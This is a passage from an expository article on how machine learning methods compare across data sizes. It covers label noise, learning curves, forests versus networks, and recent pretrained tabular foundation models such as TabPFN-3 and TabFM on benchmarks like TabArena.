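$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + a(1-2r)$$

The $r$ at the front is the same for every model, so the accuracy difference between any two models shrinks to $1-2r$ times its true value. The table applies this to models with true accuracies of 95% and 85%.

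| Share of test labels flipped | Better model | Worse model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| 10% | 86% | 78% | 8 |
| 20% | 77% | 71% | 6 |
| 30% | 68% | 64% | 4 |
| 40% | 59% | 57% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better model stays ahead until the labels are pure noise, but its lead becomes harder to detect. With 30% of labels flipped, establishing the same lead with the same confidence takes at least six times as many test cases, because the required number grows with $1/(1-2r)^2$, where $r$ is the fraction of labels flipped.

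With $K$ classes, if a fraction $r$ of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, label noise multiplies the accuracy gap by $1 - rK/(K-1)$. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) tracked a network during training on MNIST digits with 36% label noise. The network's accuracy on the noisy labels rose linearly with its accuracy on the clean ones, as the formula predicts. For regression, random noise in the outcome multiplies every R squared by the share of the variance that is not noise. If half the variance is noise, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.4 and 0.3.

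Errors in the training labels, by contrast, mainly add estimation error. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) explains that random flips in a two-class task leave the best decision rule unchanged as long as the flip rate $r$ is below one half. But the flips weaken the evidence for that rule. Where 95% of cases are truly positive, only 68% carry a positive label if $r$ is 0.3, so a method needs more rows to learn the same rule. A flexible network can also memorise the wrong labels.

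All of this assumes that the errors are random. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that classifiers generally tolerate evenly spread noise up to a tipping point, but that their robustness depends on where in the input space the errors lie. If a clinic labels every borderline scan as benign, for instance, its errors are predictable. A flexible model can learn to reproduce them, and will then score higher on the clinic's test set than a model that classifies the scans correctly.

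### Learning curves and crossings

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training rows, $N$. It is often modeled as $aN^{-b}+c$, where $c$ is the error at which the curve flattens out and $b$ sets how quickly it gets there. Suppose a shallow method has an error of $0.15 + 3/N$ and a deep one has an error of $0.02 + 3/\sqrt{N}$. The shallow method's error soon levels off near 0.15, while the deep method's error falls slowly toward 0.02.

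| Training rows | Shallow error | Deep error | Gap in points | Gap with 30% of test labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.0% | 32.0% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.3% | 11.5% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0% | 2.3% | 12.7 | 5.1 |

The curves cross at about 485 examples. The target is the same in every row of the table, so a researcher with 100 examples and one with 10,000 would reach opposite conclusions about the same task.

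Real curves for shallow methods often follow the formula. For *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students each fit models to three of 18 tables, using between 1% and 100% of the training rows. In 78% of the 1,648 curves, the formula explained more than 80% of the variation. Simple models got close to their best performance soonest. At the median exponents, halving the error above the final level takes 2.3 times as many rows for linear and logistic regression, 4.2 times for boosted trees and 8.4 times for random forests.

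Ding calls $c$ the irreducible error, but it also includes the approximation error, and it is often hard to estimate from the data. The median fitted $c$ was 0.11 for random forests and 0.21 for boosted trees, yet boosted trees had the lowest measured error on half the tables and random forests on only a third. A curve that is still falling slowly can extrapolate to an unrealistically low level. A flat curve is also hard to interpret. In *Racing to the Starting Line* (2025), which modelled improvement among cross-country runners, a kernel method's R squared for men rose only from 0.023 to 0.044 when the training set grew fivefold. The paper notes that such a curve makes a modest shortage of data an unlikely explanation for the low R squared, but can't prove that the unexplained variation is chance. Many life outcomes are similarly hard to predict.

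### The Learning Curves Database

The formula assumes that more data always helps, and that each additional row helps less than the one before. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested both assumptions. Its Learning Curves Database 1.1 covers 32 algorithms on 265 classification datasets, mostly with default settings. Training sets start at 16 rows and grow by about 9% at each step, and each curve averages 25 repetitions. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, 14.9% of the curves significantly violated at least one of the assumptions, compared with 8.1% in the older and coarser version of the database. The rates varied widely between algorithms.

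| Method | Misbehaved curves, all datasets |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5% |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained network, 210 smaller datasets only) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network with carefully chosen defaults) | 5.3% |
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | 15.8% |
| Standard neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
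| TabNet (deep network designed for tables) | 74.3% |

In 5.0% of curves, the error rose to a peak and then fell. Linear discriminant analysis typically peaks when there are about as many rows as columns, because the data are then barely enough to determine its weights. In 6.1% of curves, the error rose and had not come back down by the largest training set. For some neural networks, the error stayed high and then dropped suddenly.

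These rates partly reflect how people set up the algorithms. Putting all columns on a standard scale cut the standard neural network's misbehaviour rate from 29% to 7% on the 72 datasets. Yan and colleagues did not tune any of the methods, and they suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets. Statistically significant violations can also be tiny. A dummy classifier that always predicts the most common class misbehaved on 60% of the datasets, although most of its curves were nearly flat.

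Choosing a model from a small pilot sample is less reliable when learning curves cross. Yan and colleagues tested successive halving, which trains all the candidates on a few rows, drops the worst, and repeats with more rows. It almost always found the best or second-best of five algorithms whose curves rarely cross, but did worse with five whose curves often cross. The curves of deep networks can also cross each other. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that on PCam, a collection of tissue images, DenseNet121 beats the smaller MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples but loses to it with 240.

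### Forests and networks below 10,000 examples

*When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, Kinfu and colleagues, 2021) compared random forests with neural networks on tabular data, photographs and sound, with at most 10,000 examples of each. The networks used on the 72 tabular datasets had one to three hidden layers. Results varied widely between these datasets, but forests tended to be more accurate than networks at the larger sample sizes.

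On CIFAR-10 photographs, forests were more accurate than convolutional networks with very few images, but the networks overtook them at around 100. When the networks were limited to the forests' training time, they needed around 1,000 images to overtake them. A pretrained ResNet-18 was the most accurate model at 10,000 images in every task, and with 90 classes from CIFAR-100, it beat the forest at every sample size. On recordings of spoken digits, with at most 480 examples, the forest was best or roughly tied for best at nearly every sample size.

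The exact crossing points are unreliable. Xu and colleagues used 30% of the official test images as validation data to decide when to stop training the networks. In a three-class task that is 900 labelled images, so a network "trained on 100 images" also relied on nine times as many for validation. The ResNet-18 also benefited from pretraining. The forests, however, had a disadvantage unrelated to sample size, because they received pixel values without their positions. For the tables, Xu and colleagues tuned each method once on the full dataset and kept those settings for the smaller samples. They did not test boosted trees.

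### Tables with at most 500 rows

*PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) collected 44 two-class tables with 32 to 500 rows. It compared logistic regression with two pretrained networks, TabPFN and HyperFast, and with two systems that search automatically over many kinds of model, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon. Logistic regression matched or beat the best of the other four on 16% of the tables. Its AUC was within 1% of the best on 34% of the tables and within 3% on 55%.

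That comparison is somewhat unfair to logistic regression, because the best of four noisy scores is partly due to luck. On a table with 100 rows divided equally between the classes, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Across all 44 tables, TabPFN and AutoPrognosis ranked significantly higher than logistic regression, and HyperFast and AutoGluon did not. But TabPFN's developers had used 45% of the tables when designing its pretraining. Without those tables, none of the differences between methods was significant.

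Knauer and colleagues also looked for properties of the tables that predict a method's advantage over logistic regression. For the automatic systems, the strongest predictors were mostly measures of dataset complexity. For the pretrained networks, nearly all of them described how the values in the columns are distributed, perhaps because these networks do better on tables that resemble their pretraining data. This evidence is weak because they tested 3,932 properties on only 44 tables. By chance alone, about two of those properties would have a correlation stronger than 0.5 with any one method's advantage.

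### Rare classes and complicated boundaries

Class imbalance can cause a shortage of data even in a large dataset. If a class makes up 1% of a dataset with 10,000 rows, it has only 100 examples. *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity* (Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether extra layers help with this problem, using neural networks with one to five hidden layers.

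Their first task was a version of the striped dataset. They divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal stripes with alternating labels, then removed up to 15 in every 16 examples of one class. Extra layers clearly helped. Trained on up to 5,000 examples, the five-layer network was perfect on two and four stripes at every level of imbalance. It did moderately to very well on eight stripes but did not come close to solving 16 or 32.

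Lack of data can't explain why the networks failed on the balanced version with 32 stripes, where each stripe held about 156 examples. A nearest-neighbour rule would misclassify about 0.3% of examples there, by the calculation used earlier for N3. The networks were small, with at most 16 units per layer, and larger ones might have done better. Still, the result fits the earlier prediction that a simple method can beat a deep network on stripes.

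In the second task, Ghosh and colleagues used two classes that were bell-shaped clouds of points in five dimensions and moved them closer together. Depth made almost no difference, except when the clouds coincided completely and there was nothing meaningful to learn. Otherwise, depth had little error to remove because the best boundary between two round clouds of equal width is flat, so even a linear model has no approximation error, and the errors in the overlapping region are irreducible.

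Real images combine both difficulties. Ghosh and colleagues chose pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and cut one class to as little as 2.5% of the data. On easy pairs of clothing, imbalance made almost no difference to a network with one convolutional layer. On hard pairs, its score (the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes) fell by about 70 points. Adding one or two layers sometimes helped on Fashion-MNIST, but adding more hurt. Extra layers seldom helped on CIFAR-10. They think that the deeper networks overfitted, and that the resulting estimation error cancelled out the reduction in approximation error. They did not test pretrained networks or standard remedies for imbalance, such as giving the rare class more weight.

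### Does more data always favour deep learning?

More data favours deep learning when the shallow method has a high approximation error and the deep one is trained from scratch. Both conditions hold in the invented example above, and roughly hold for the convolutional networks that Xu and colleagues trained on photographs. More data does not always favour deep learning, however. Forests kept their lead on Xu's tables, and boosted trees often gain on neural networks as tables get larger. Yan and colleagues found that CatBoost and RealMLP both performed strongly on datasets with fewer than 10,000 training rows and on larger ones.

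For pretrained networks, the pattern can reverse. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) measured learning curves on nine datasets for predicting loan default and four for predicting the share of a loan that the lender loses after default. All methods used their default settings. The table compares TabPFN-3, a recent pretrained network, with CatBoost.

| Task and score | Rows | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Gap |
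|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, AUC | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Default, AUC | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.009 |
| Share lost, R squared | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| Share lost, R squared | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.026 |

The deep method's lead was largest on small samples and shrank as the data grew. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) found the same pattern for childhood anaemia. TabPFN was ahead with fewer than about 200 training rows from the target country. With more rows, boosted trees mostly caught up, and logistic regression eventually approached the boosted trees. Pretraining on many other tables biases a network toward likely rules, which reduces its estimation error. As with text, this should help most when labels are scarce.

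In the long run, more data should also shrink the lead that a deep network trained from scratch has over some shallow methods. Xu and colleagues note that a random forest with enough trees, depth and data approaches the irreducible error. If a deep network does too, the gap must eventually shrink towards zero, although on layered data this could take more examples than anyone will collect. Logistic regression on the original columns has no such guarantee, so a deep network's lead over it can persist no matter how much data there is.

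Pretrained models still need data if users rely on the predicted probabilities. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known. Pretrained networks were less overconfident than other models trained on small samples, but they still needed an adequate sample and validation. After recalibration on 500 local rows, they were equivalent to a corrected form of logistic regression recalibrated the same way.

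## Evidence from tables: trees, neural networks and pretrained models

Pretrained networks led on the small credit and anaemia datasets, but that lead is recent. For years after XGBoost appeared in 2016, boosted trees were the usual choice for tabular data, and careful comparisons supported that choice.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks on 45 tables covering subjects such as house prices, credit and particle physics. In the main experiments they capped training sets at 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each table, which took 20,000 hours of computing in total. The tree ensembles were more accurate on average at every tuning budget. The gap was narrower on tables with only numerical columns, but most of it remained, even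 though many researchers had blamed the networks' poor results on categorical columns, which hold labels such as job titles.

Grinsztajn and colleagues left out any table on which an untuned linear model scored within 5% of both an untuned network and untuned boosted trees. The choice of method therefore makes a difference on the 45 tables they kept, but the results don't measure how common such tables are.

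### Smoothing, padding and rotating the tables

To find out why the trees won, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and measured how the gap changed. In one test they replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, and left the test labels alone. A little smoothing markedly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. The trees must have been using sharp local detail that the networks had apparently missed. That detail was real, because the trees predicted the unaltered test labels less accurately without it. For example, a rent subsidy that stops at an income of 30,000 euros produces a sudden jump in the data. A tree can reproduce the jump with a single split, while a network trained by gradient descent tends to fit a gentle slope first.

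Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested how uninformative columns affect accuracy. Dropping the least important half of the columns barely changed the accuracy of boosted trees, so many columns in typical tables add little information about the target. Dropping them narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet (here a plain network with shortcuts between layers), while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

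The last test rotated the tables, replacing the original columns with mixtures of them. This reversed the order, and the networks now beat the trees. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same because its first layer can undo any rotation $Q$:

$$W_1x = (W_1Q^{\mathsf T})(Qx)$$

The random starting weights are usually drawn without a bias toward any direction, so training can reach weights suited to the rotated table as easily as weights suited to the original. Rotation does affect trees, because each cut uses a single column. The rule "older than 65" takes one cut on an age column. If a rotation mixes age with blood pressure, the same boundary runs diagonally, and a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of cuts. For the eight leaves used earlier to illustrate complexity measures, rotation would instead turn a diagonal boundary into one that needs a single cut. Real tables evidently resemble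 the age example more often, since people usually record quantities that are meaningful on their own.

Rotation also helps explain why padding hurts plain networks. A method that treats all mixtures of columns alike has to work out which directions are the original columns before it can discard a useless one. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of useless columns. This fits the theory of relevant directions, in which a network can find a few useful directions among many but needs more data for every useless one.

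### Nineteen algorithms on 176 tables

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) ran a larger and less selective comparison in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* Their 176 classification datasets ranged from 32 rows to more than a million. They tested 19 algorithms with up to 30 settings each, training over half a million models. The table gives some of the results on the 98 datasets that nearly all the algorithms could complete. TabPFN, the only pretrained network in the table, was trained on at most 3,000 rows from each dataset.

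| Algorithm | Average rank by accuracy | Best rank | Worst rank | Median training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.5 | 1 | 18 | 2.1 s |
| TabPFN | 5.9 | 1 | 18 | 0.01 s |
| XGBoost | 6.9 | 1 | 17 | 0.4 s |
| ResNet | 7.7 | 1 | 19 | 9.3 s |
| SAINT (transformer) | 7.9 | 1 | 19 | 146 s |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 1 | 19 | 0.2 s |
| LightGBM | 8.5 | 1 | 19 | 0.3 s |
| Logistic regression | 12.2 | 1 | 19 | 0.03 s |
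| Nearest neighbours | 13.7 | 1 | 19 | under 0.01 s |

Of the 19 algorithms, 18 came first on at least one dataset and 13 came last on at least one. The six that never came last each placed 17th or 18th at least once. Some of these placings are luck, because many of the datasets are small and algorithms often tie on accuracy. On log loss, which separates methods more finely, TabPFN was significantly better on average than every other algorithm.

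McElfresh and colleagues concluded that researchers had overemphasised the choice between boosted trees and neural networks. They measured how much CatBoost's log loss improved when they tried 30 settings instead of the default. On about a third of the datasets, this gain was larger than the difference between the best untuned boosted trees and the best untuned network. On the other two-thirds, the choice between trees and networks mattered more than light tuning. Their stronger evidence is that on many datasets, a simple baseline such as logistic regression or a single tree came within 1% of the best result, on a scale where the worst algorithm scores 0 and the best scores 1.

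Boosted trees did comparatively well on large tables, and XGBoost was the best of the 19 methods on the seven largest. Boosted trees also did well on what McElfresh and colleagues call irregular tables, whose columns have heavy tails or differ a lot in how skewed they are. But neither property reliably predicts how well boosted trees will do. The correlation between the logarithm of the row count and XGBoost's relative log loss was between −0.27 and −0.18, so size accounts for at most about 7% of the variation.

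Exceptions are easy to find in TabZilla, the same researchers' collection of the 36 hardest datasets. TabNet, a deep network, did best on "elevators", which has some of the most uneven tails in the collection. XGBoost did best on "poker-hand", which has very regular columns but a million rows. Boosted trees came first on 23 of the 36 datasets, networks on 11 and support vector machines on 2. This isn't a fair sample of tables, though, because the researchers deliberately added datasets on which boosted trees had done badly.

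### Why extreme values hurt networks more

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, proposed a mechanism for the result on irregular tables. They wrote the prediction of a trained network as its starting prediction plus all the small changes made during training, one step at a time. If each step is small enough, both a network and a set of boosted trees then have the form

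$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{t}\gamma_t\sum_{i} K_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it}$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the step size. The term $g_{it}$ measures how the loss on training example $i$ changes with its prediction at step $t$, and $K_t(x,x_i)$ determines how strongly that example influences the prediction for a new case $x$. The two methods differ only in $K_t$.

For boosted trees, $K_t$ is $1/n$ if $x$ falls in the same leaf as $x_i$, where $n$ is the number of training examples in the leaf, and 0 otherwise, so the weights add up to 1 for any $x$. A network's $K_t$ is the product of the gradients of its output at $x$ and at $x_i$, and it has no upper limit. In the simplest network, $f(x)=wx$, the gradient with respect to the weight $w$ is $x$, so $K_t(x,x_i)$ is proportional to $x\,x_i$. Suppose the highest income in the training data is 100,000 euros and a new customer earns 5 million. Each correction made in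 training then changes the network's prediction for this customer 50 times as much as its prediction for the top earner in the training data. A tree puts the customer in the leaf with the other high earners and predicts their average.

Jeffares and colleagues tested the idea on several of the tables Grinsztajn and colleagues had used. They sorted the rows by distance from the centre of the data, then built test sets with a rising share of rows from the most distant tenth. The trees had lower error even without these rows. As the share rose, the network's error grew faster than the trees', and the network's kernel weights moved further from their values in training.

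This supports the mechanism, but extreme values can't be the whole reason trees outperformed the networks. In the 2022 comparison, Grinsztajn and colleagues reshaped each numerical column into a bell curve before training the networks, which pulls in the extremes, and the trees still performed better. Reshaping columns one at a time leaves some irregularity, though, since a row can have an unusual combination of ordinary values.

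### How a tabular foundation model makes a prediction

An ordinary network starts with random weights and learns everything from the table at hand. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on millions of other tables, nearly always artificial ones. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that real tables are too scarce for this because companies rarely publish them.

A program creates each practice table from a structural causal model, a set of random rules by which some columns determine others. One table might have a column B that jumps when column A passes a threshold, a label that depends on B and C, and a column D that affects nothing. The program adds noise and hides the labels of some rows. The network receives the other rows with their labels, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives the hidden labels high probability. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about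 130 million practice tables for TabPFN, and Kong and Das report hundreds of millions for Google's TabFM.

The network is learning to approximate a calculation from Bayesian statistics. Let $\phi$ be a possible set of rules behind a table, $p(\phi)$ the frequency with which the generator produces those rules, and $D$ the labelled rows. The ideal prediction for a new row $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

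which averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighted by how plausible each is given $D$.

For example, suppose the generator produces only two kinds of table, equally often. In one kind, patients on a high dose recover 90% of the time and patients on a low dose 10%. In the other, the dose has no effect and everyone recovers half the time. The labelled rows are two high-dose patients who recovered and two low-dose patients who did not. The first kind of table produces these outcomes with probability $0.9^4=0.656$ and the second with probability $0.5^4=0.063$, so the dose matters with probability 0.913. The ideal forecast for the next high-dose patient is $0.913\times0.9+0.087\times0.5$, or about 87%. For realistic generators nobody can compute the integral, as *Seldon TFM family* notes. But the ideal forecast has the lowest expected log loss, so a network trained to predict hidden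 labels moves towards it without computing the integral.

The user gives the trained model a table of labelled rows and the new rows to predict. The model makes its predictions in a single forward pass, without changing its weights. Each TabPFN block has two stages of attention, an operation that lets one part of the input draw information from others in proportion to their relevance. As *MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes it, the values within a row first exchange information across columns, then the values in a column exchange information across rows. New rows can draw on labelled rows but not on each other. TabPFN resembles a kernel method in that its predictions draw on similar labelled rows, but it infers a suitable measure of similarity from the table.

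Attention across rows is expensive. With $N_c$ labelled rows and $N_q$ new ones, its cost grows in proportion to

$$N_c^2 + N_cN_q$$

so ten times as many labelled rows make the first term a hundred times as large. Recent versions can store their processed form of the labelled rows and reuse it, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). TabICL, another pretrained network, saves work by compressing each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows. TabFM combines the two designs, with alternating attention first and compression afterwards.

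These savings have quickly raised the size limit. The table lists the successive versions of TabPFN, made by the German company Prior Labs and academic colleagues. The row limits in the table come from *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3*.

| Version | Published | Intended maximum of training rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000, numerical columns only |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 |
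| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Trees no longer had an advantage in the TabArena benchmark. To build it, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. The rest included duplicates, images turned into columns, artificial tasks and data with licensing problems. Only 12 of the tables that Grinsztajn and colleagues used and 13 of those that McElfresh and colleagues used met the criteria. The older comparisons therefore rely partly on tables that don't represent the problems people want to solve.

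When each model's predictions were averaged across hyperparameter settings, the top three on the full benchmark were TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP. TabM and RealMLP are networks trained from scratch, so deep learning had roughly caught up with boosted trees even without pretraining. Pretrained networks did better still on tables small enough for them to handle. TabPFN v2 won by a large margin on the 33 tables with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. An ensemble of all the model types predicted best overall, and Erickson and colleagues argue that this makes trees versus networks a false choice.

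The live TabArena leaderboard changed quickly after that. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces its ratings for the 36 smaller datasets as of 10 June 2026. The last column shows win rates calculated from the rating differences with the usual Elo formula.

| Model | Type | Elo | Expected share of wins for TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | pretrained network | 1642 | – |
| RealMLP | network trained from scratch | 1483 | 71% |
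| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1389 | 81% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1362 | 83% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1324 | 86% |

The boosted trees in this table had the benefit of tuning and averaging, so the comparison is fair to them.

Most of the more impressive figures come from the companies that make the models. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that one forward pass of its model beat every other model on TabArena, including tuned ensembles. A paid version that uses more computation per table led all models from other makers by over 200 Elo, and by 420 on the benchmark's largest tables. Léo Grinsztajn, the paper's first author, also led the 2022 study in which trees won. Kong and Das, of Google, report that TabFM consistently outperformed heavily tuned conventional methods on TabArena's 51 tables.

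By September, TabFM had a rating of 1764 and Causilo, a newer model from Nums AI, had 1793, according to *Nums AI lance Causilo, un modèle de fondation tabulaire* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a news summary written by AI agents. A TabArena maintainer reran Causilo and got 1794. *中国团队发布LimiX-2，结构化数据基础模型登顶国际榜单* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the makers' figure of 1935 for LimiX-2. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) presented Amazon's new model as the leading single model on TabArena. These announcements are not fully consistent, and some may compare different versions or settings.

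Outside tests are more useful here. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, written for an analyst website in October 2026, compared 13 models on 19 real datasets of 435 to 48,800 rows. Its ratings average 1000 across the 13 models, so they are not on the same scale as TabArena's.

| Model | Elo on 19 datasets |
|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1503 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1438 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1363 |
| TabFM | 1325 |
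| Causilo | 1192 |
| TabICLv2 | 1022 |
| Mitra-v2 | 977 |
| TabPFN-3 | 961 |
| Mitra | 803 |
| LightGBM | 673 |
| CatBoost | 660 |
| Logistic regression | 554 |
| XGBoost | 527 |

All nine pretrained networks, including the Kumo model that NVIDIA (2026) released in late September, rank above all four shallow methods. The size of their lead is less reliable, because XGBoost ranked below logistic regression, which suggests that the trees had little or no tuning. The order among the pretrained networks also differs from TabArena's, where Causilo ranked above TabFM. Developers can check a model against the public leaderboard while they build it, even if they pretrain it only on synthetic tables, so a narrow first place on TabArena is weak evidence that a model is better than its rivals.

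Pretrained networks have also outperformed other models in finance and biomedicine. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than several tree-based models and a fine-tuned language model. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables and found that pretrained networks were the most accurate family, although trees and tuned ordinary networks were highly competitive.

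A model can also get a high Elo rating from very small leads, like the one TabPFN-3 had over CatBoost on the largest samples in the credit study.

### Where boosted trees still lead or cost less

TabArena includes only tables for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026) extended the comparison to 142 tables, many with harder splits. In a temporal split, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. In a grouped split, the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as patients of a newly opened hospital.

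Pretrained networks were significantly better than all other models on half of the 142 tables and tied with the best of the others on another 20%. TabICLv2 alone was first on 19%. On the remaining 42 tables, trees or ordinary networks clearly won. These tables tended to be large, wide, grouped or ordered in time, or to have categorical columns with many different values. But these properties often occur together. For example, 57% of the temporal tables have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. In a joint analysis, only two properties made a significant difference: more than 100,000 training rows and the need for a grouped split.

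Prior Labs states that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns. This seems to conflict with *Beyond IID*, where TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 fell far behind on the 22 tables with over 100,000 rows. Both findings could be true, because some of those 22 tables are wide or ordered in time, and *Beyond IID* also compared the two models with tuned neural networks. *Beyond IID* is more credible on this point because its authors include makers of both TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, who had no motive to make their own models look bad. However, it did not test fine-tuning, which might help pretrained networks on large tables.

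The number of columns alone can rule out a pretrained model. TabPFN-3 accepts up to 2,000 columns, according to Prior Labs, while a table of human gene activity can have 20,000. Categorical columns may matter too. A rule of thumb from another benchmark, TabBench, reproduced in mindfulmodeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, recommends boosted trees for small classification tables with many categorical columns, and pretrained networks when there are fewer than 44,000 rows and less than 15% of the columns are categorical. The joint analysis in *Beyond IID* found no significant effect of categorical columns with many values, but that is a different property from having many categorical columns.

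Trained tree models also need less computation to make predictions. To score a new customer, a boosted model follows one short path through each of its trees, which an ordinary processor can do very quickly. A pretrained network has to pass the customer's row through many layers and compare it with the stored training rows, usually on a graphics processor. It saves time before prediction, however, because it needs no tuning. On small tables in the tests by McElfresh and colleagues, the original TabPFN took almost no time to train but 2.4 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, longer than any other algorithm.

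Newer versions are much faster, but *Beyond IID* still found that prediction took a lot of computation. The pretrained network TabDPT would have needed eight million forward passes for a table with a million rows. Huang found that several tree-based models made predictions faster than TabFM. Ioannidis reports that trees and tuned ordinary networks often performed best when prediction time or training resources were limited. TabPFN-3 can process a million rows on one H100, a data-centre chip that many hospitals and small firms don't own. Its licence allows free use only for research and internal evaluation, so commercial users have to pay, whereas the common tree packages are free.

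Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report* describes a tool that avoids the large model's slow predictions by training a small network or a tree ensemble to imitate it on a particular table. The company states that the copy keeps most of the accuracy and runs orders of magnitude faster. If so, some future tree ensembles will be accurate because they learned from a deep network, much like the one-hidden-layer networks mentioned earlier.

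### What pretraining changed

Greater depth is not the main reason networks overtook trees on tables. In the June 2026 ratings, RealMLP led LightGBM by 94 points without pretraining on other tables, and the pretrained TabPFN-3 led RealMLP by another 159. The two networks also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain all 159 points, but the gap suggests that pretraining accounts for the larger share of the lead on small tables.

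The pretrained network probably works by replacing the biases that limited ordinary networks. Many synthetic tables contain sudden jumps and useless columns, so a network trained on millions of them can learn to account for both. The attention stages also handle each column separately, which removes the rotation invariance that made useless columns so harmful. This explanation fits the tests by Grinsztajn and colleagues, but it remains an inference until someone repeats those tests on pretrained networks.

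Pretraining data have to resemble the task. Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave a leading language model whole tables as text and asked it to fill in the missing labels in one pass, without tools. Across 31 datasets reduced to different numbers of columns, it was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns rose. Simple, decades-old methods did better. According to *Seldon TFM family*, a network pretrained on synthetic tables works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those it was trained on. This may be why grouped data remain difficult, since a generator that draws every row from the same rules gives the network no practice in predicting for a new group, such as a new hospital.

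Pretrained models first showed an advantage on small datasets for two reasons. Pretraining reduces estimation error, which matters most when rows are scarce, and the computation required for attention limited the first TabPFN to 1,000 rows. The small-data pattern of 2023 and 2025 therefore partly reflected how much data the models could process. That limit has since risen from 1,000 rows to around 100,000.

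Prior Labs reports a lead of 420 Elo points on TabArena's largest tables, compared with 200 overall. This can be consistent with the statistical reason, because Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. Chance affects scores less on a large table, so a slightly better model wins more consistently, and its Elo lead can grow even as its accuracy lead shrinks.

These results do not imply that tables have the layered structure that makes depth valuable for photographs. A tabular foundation model uses its layers to carry out a general procedure for learning from a table, not to build features for one dataset. xRFM, the kernel method with a tree structure, also competed with the best methods of mid-2025 without stacked layers. The theory predicted a small gap between deep and shallow methods on tables on the assumption that both start from scratch, which pretrained networks do not.

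## How far algorithms differ on one dataset, and whether the best can be predicted

The spread in accuracy between the best and worst algorithms on a dataset shows how much the choice of algorithm matters there, which can't be inferred from an average lead such as the one pretrained networks now have on tabular data. As tasks get harder, this spread seems more likely to rise and then fall than to grow steadily. It would be narrow on easy tasks, where every method is close to the highest achievable accuracy, wide on hard tasks with structure that only some methods can learn, and narrow again where noise dominates.

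Part of this hypothesis follows from arithmetic. If two classes are equally common and the best possible accuracy is 60%, methods that do no worse than guessing can differ by at most 10 points. On easy datasets, the possible gap depends on how "easy" is defined. If it means that the median method scores 99%, the better half of the methods must be within 1 point of each other. If it means only that some method scores 99%, the gap between methods can be almost any size. For example, on the eight leaves used earlier, a straight line makes no errors and the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels every leaf.

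### Hand's case for simple methods

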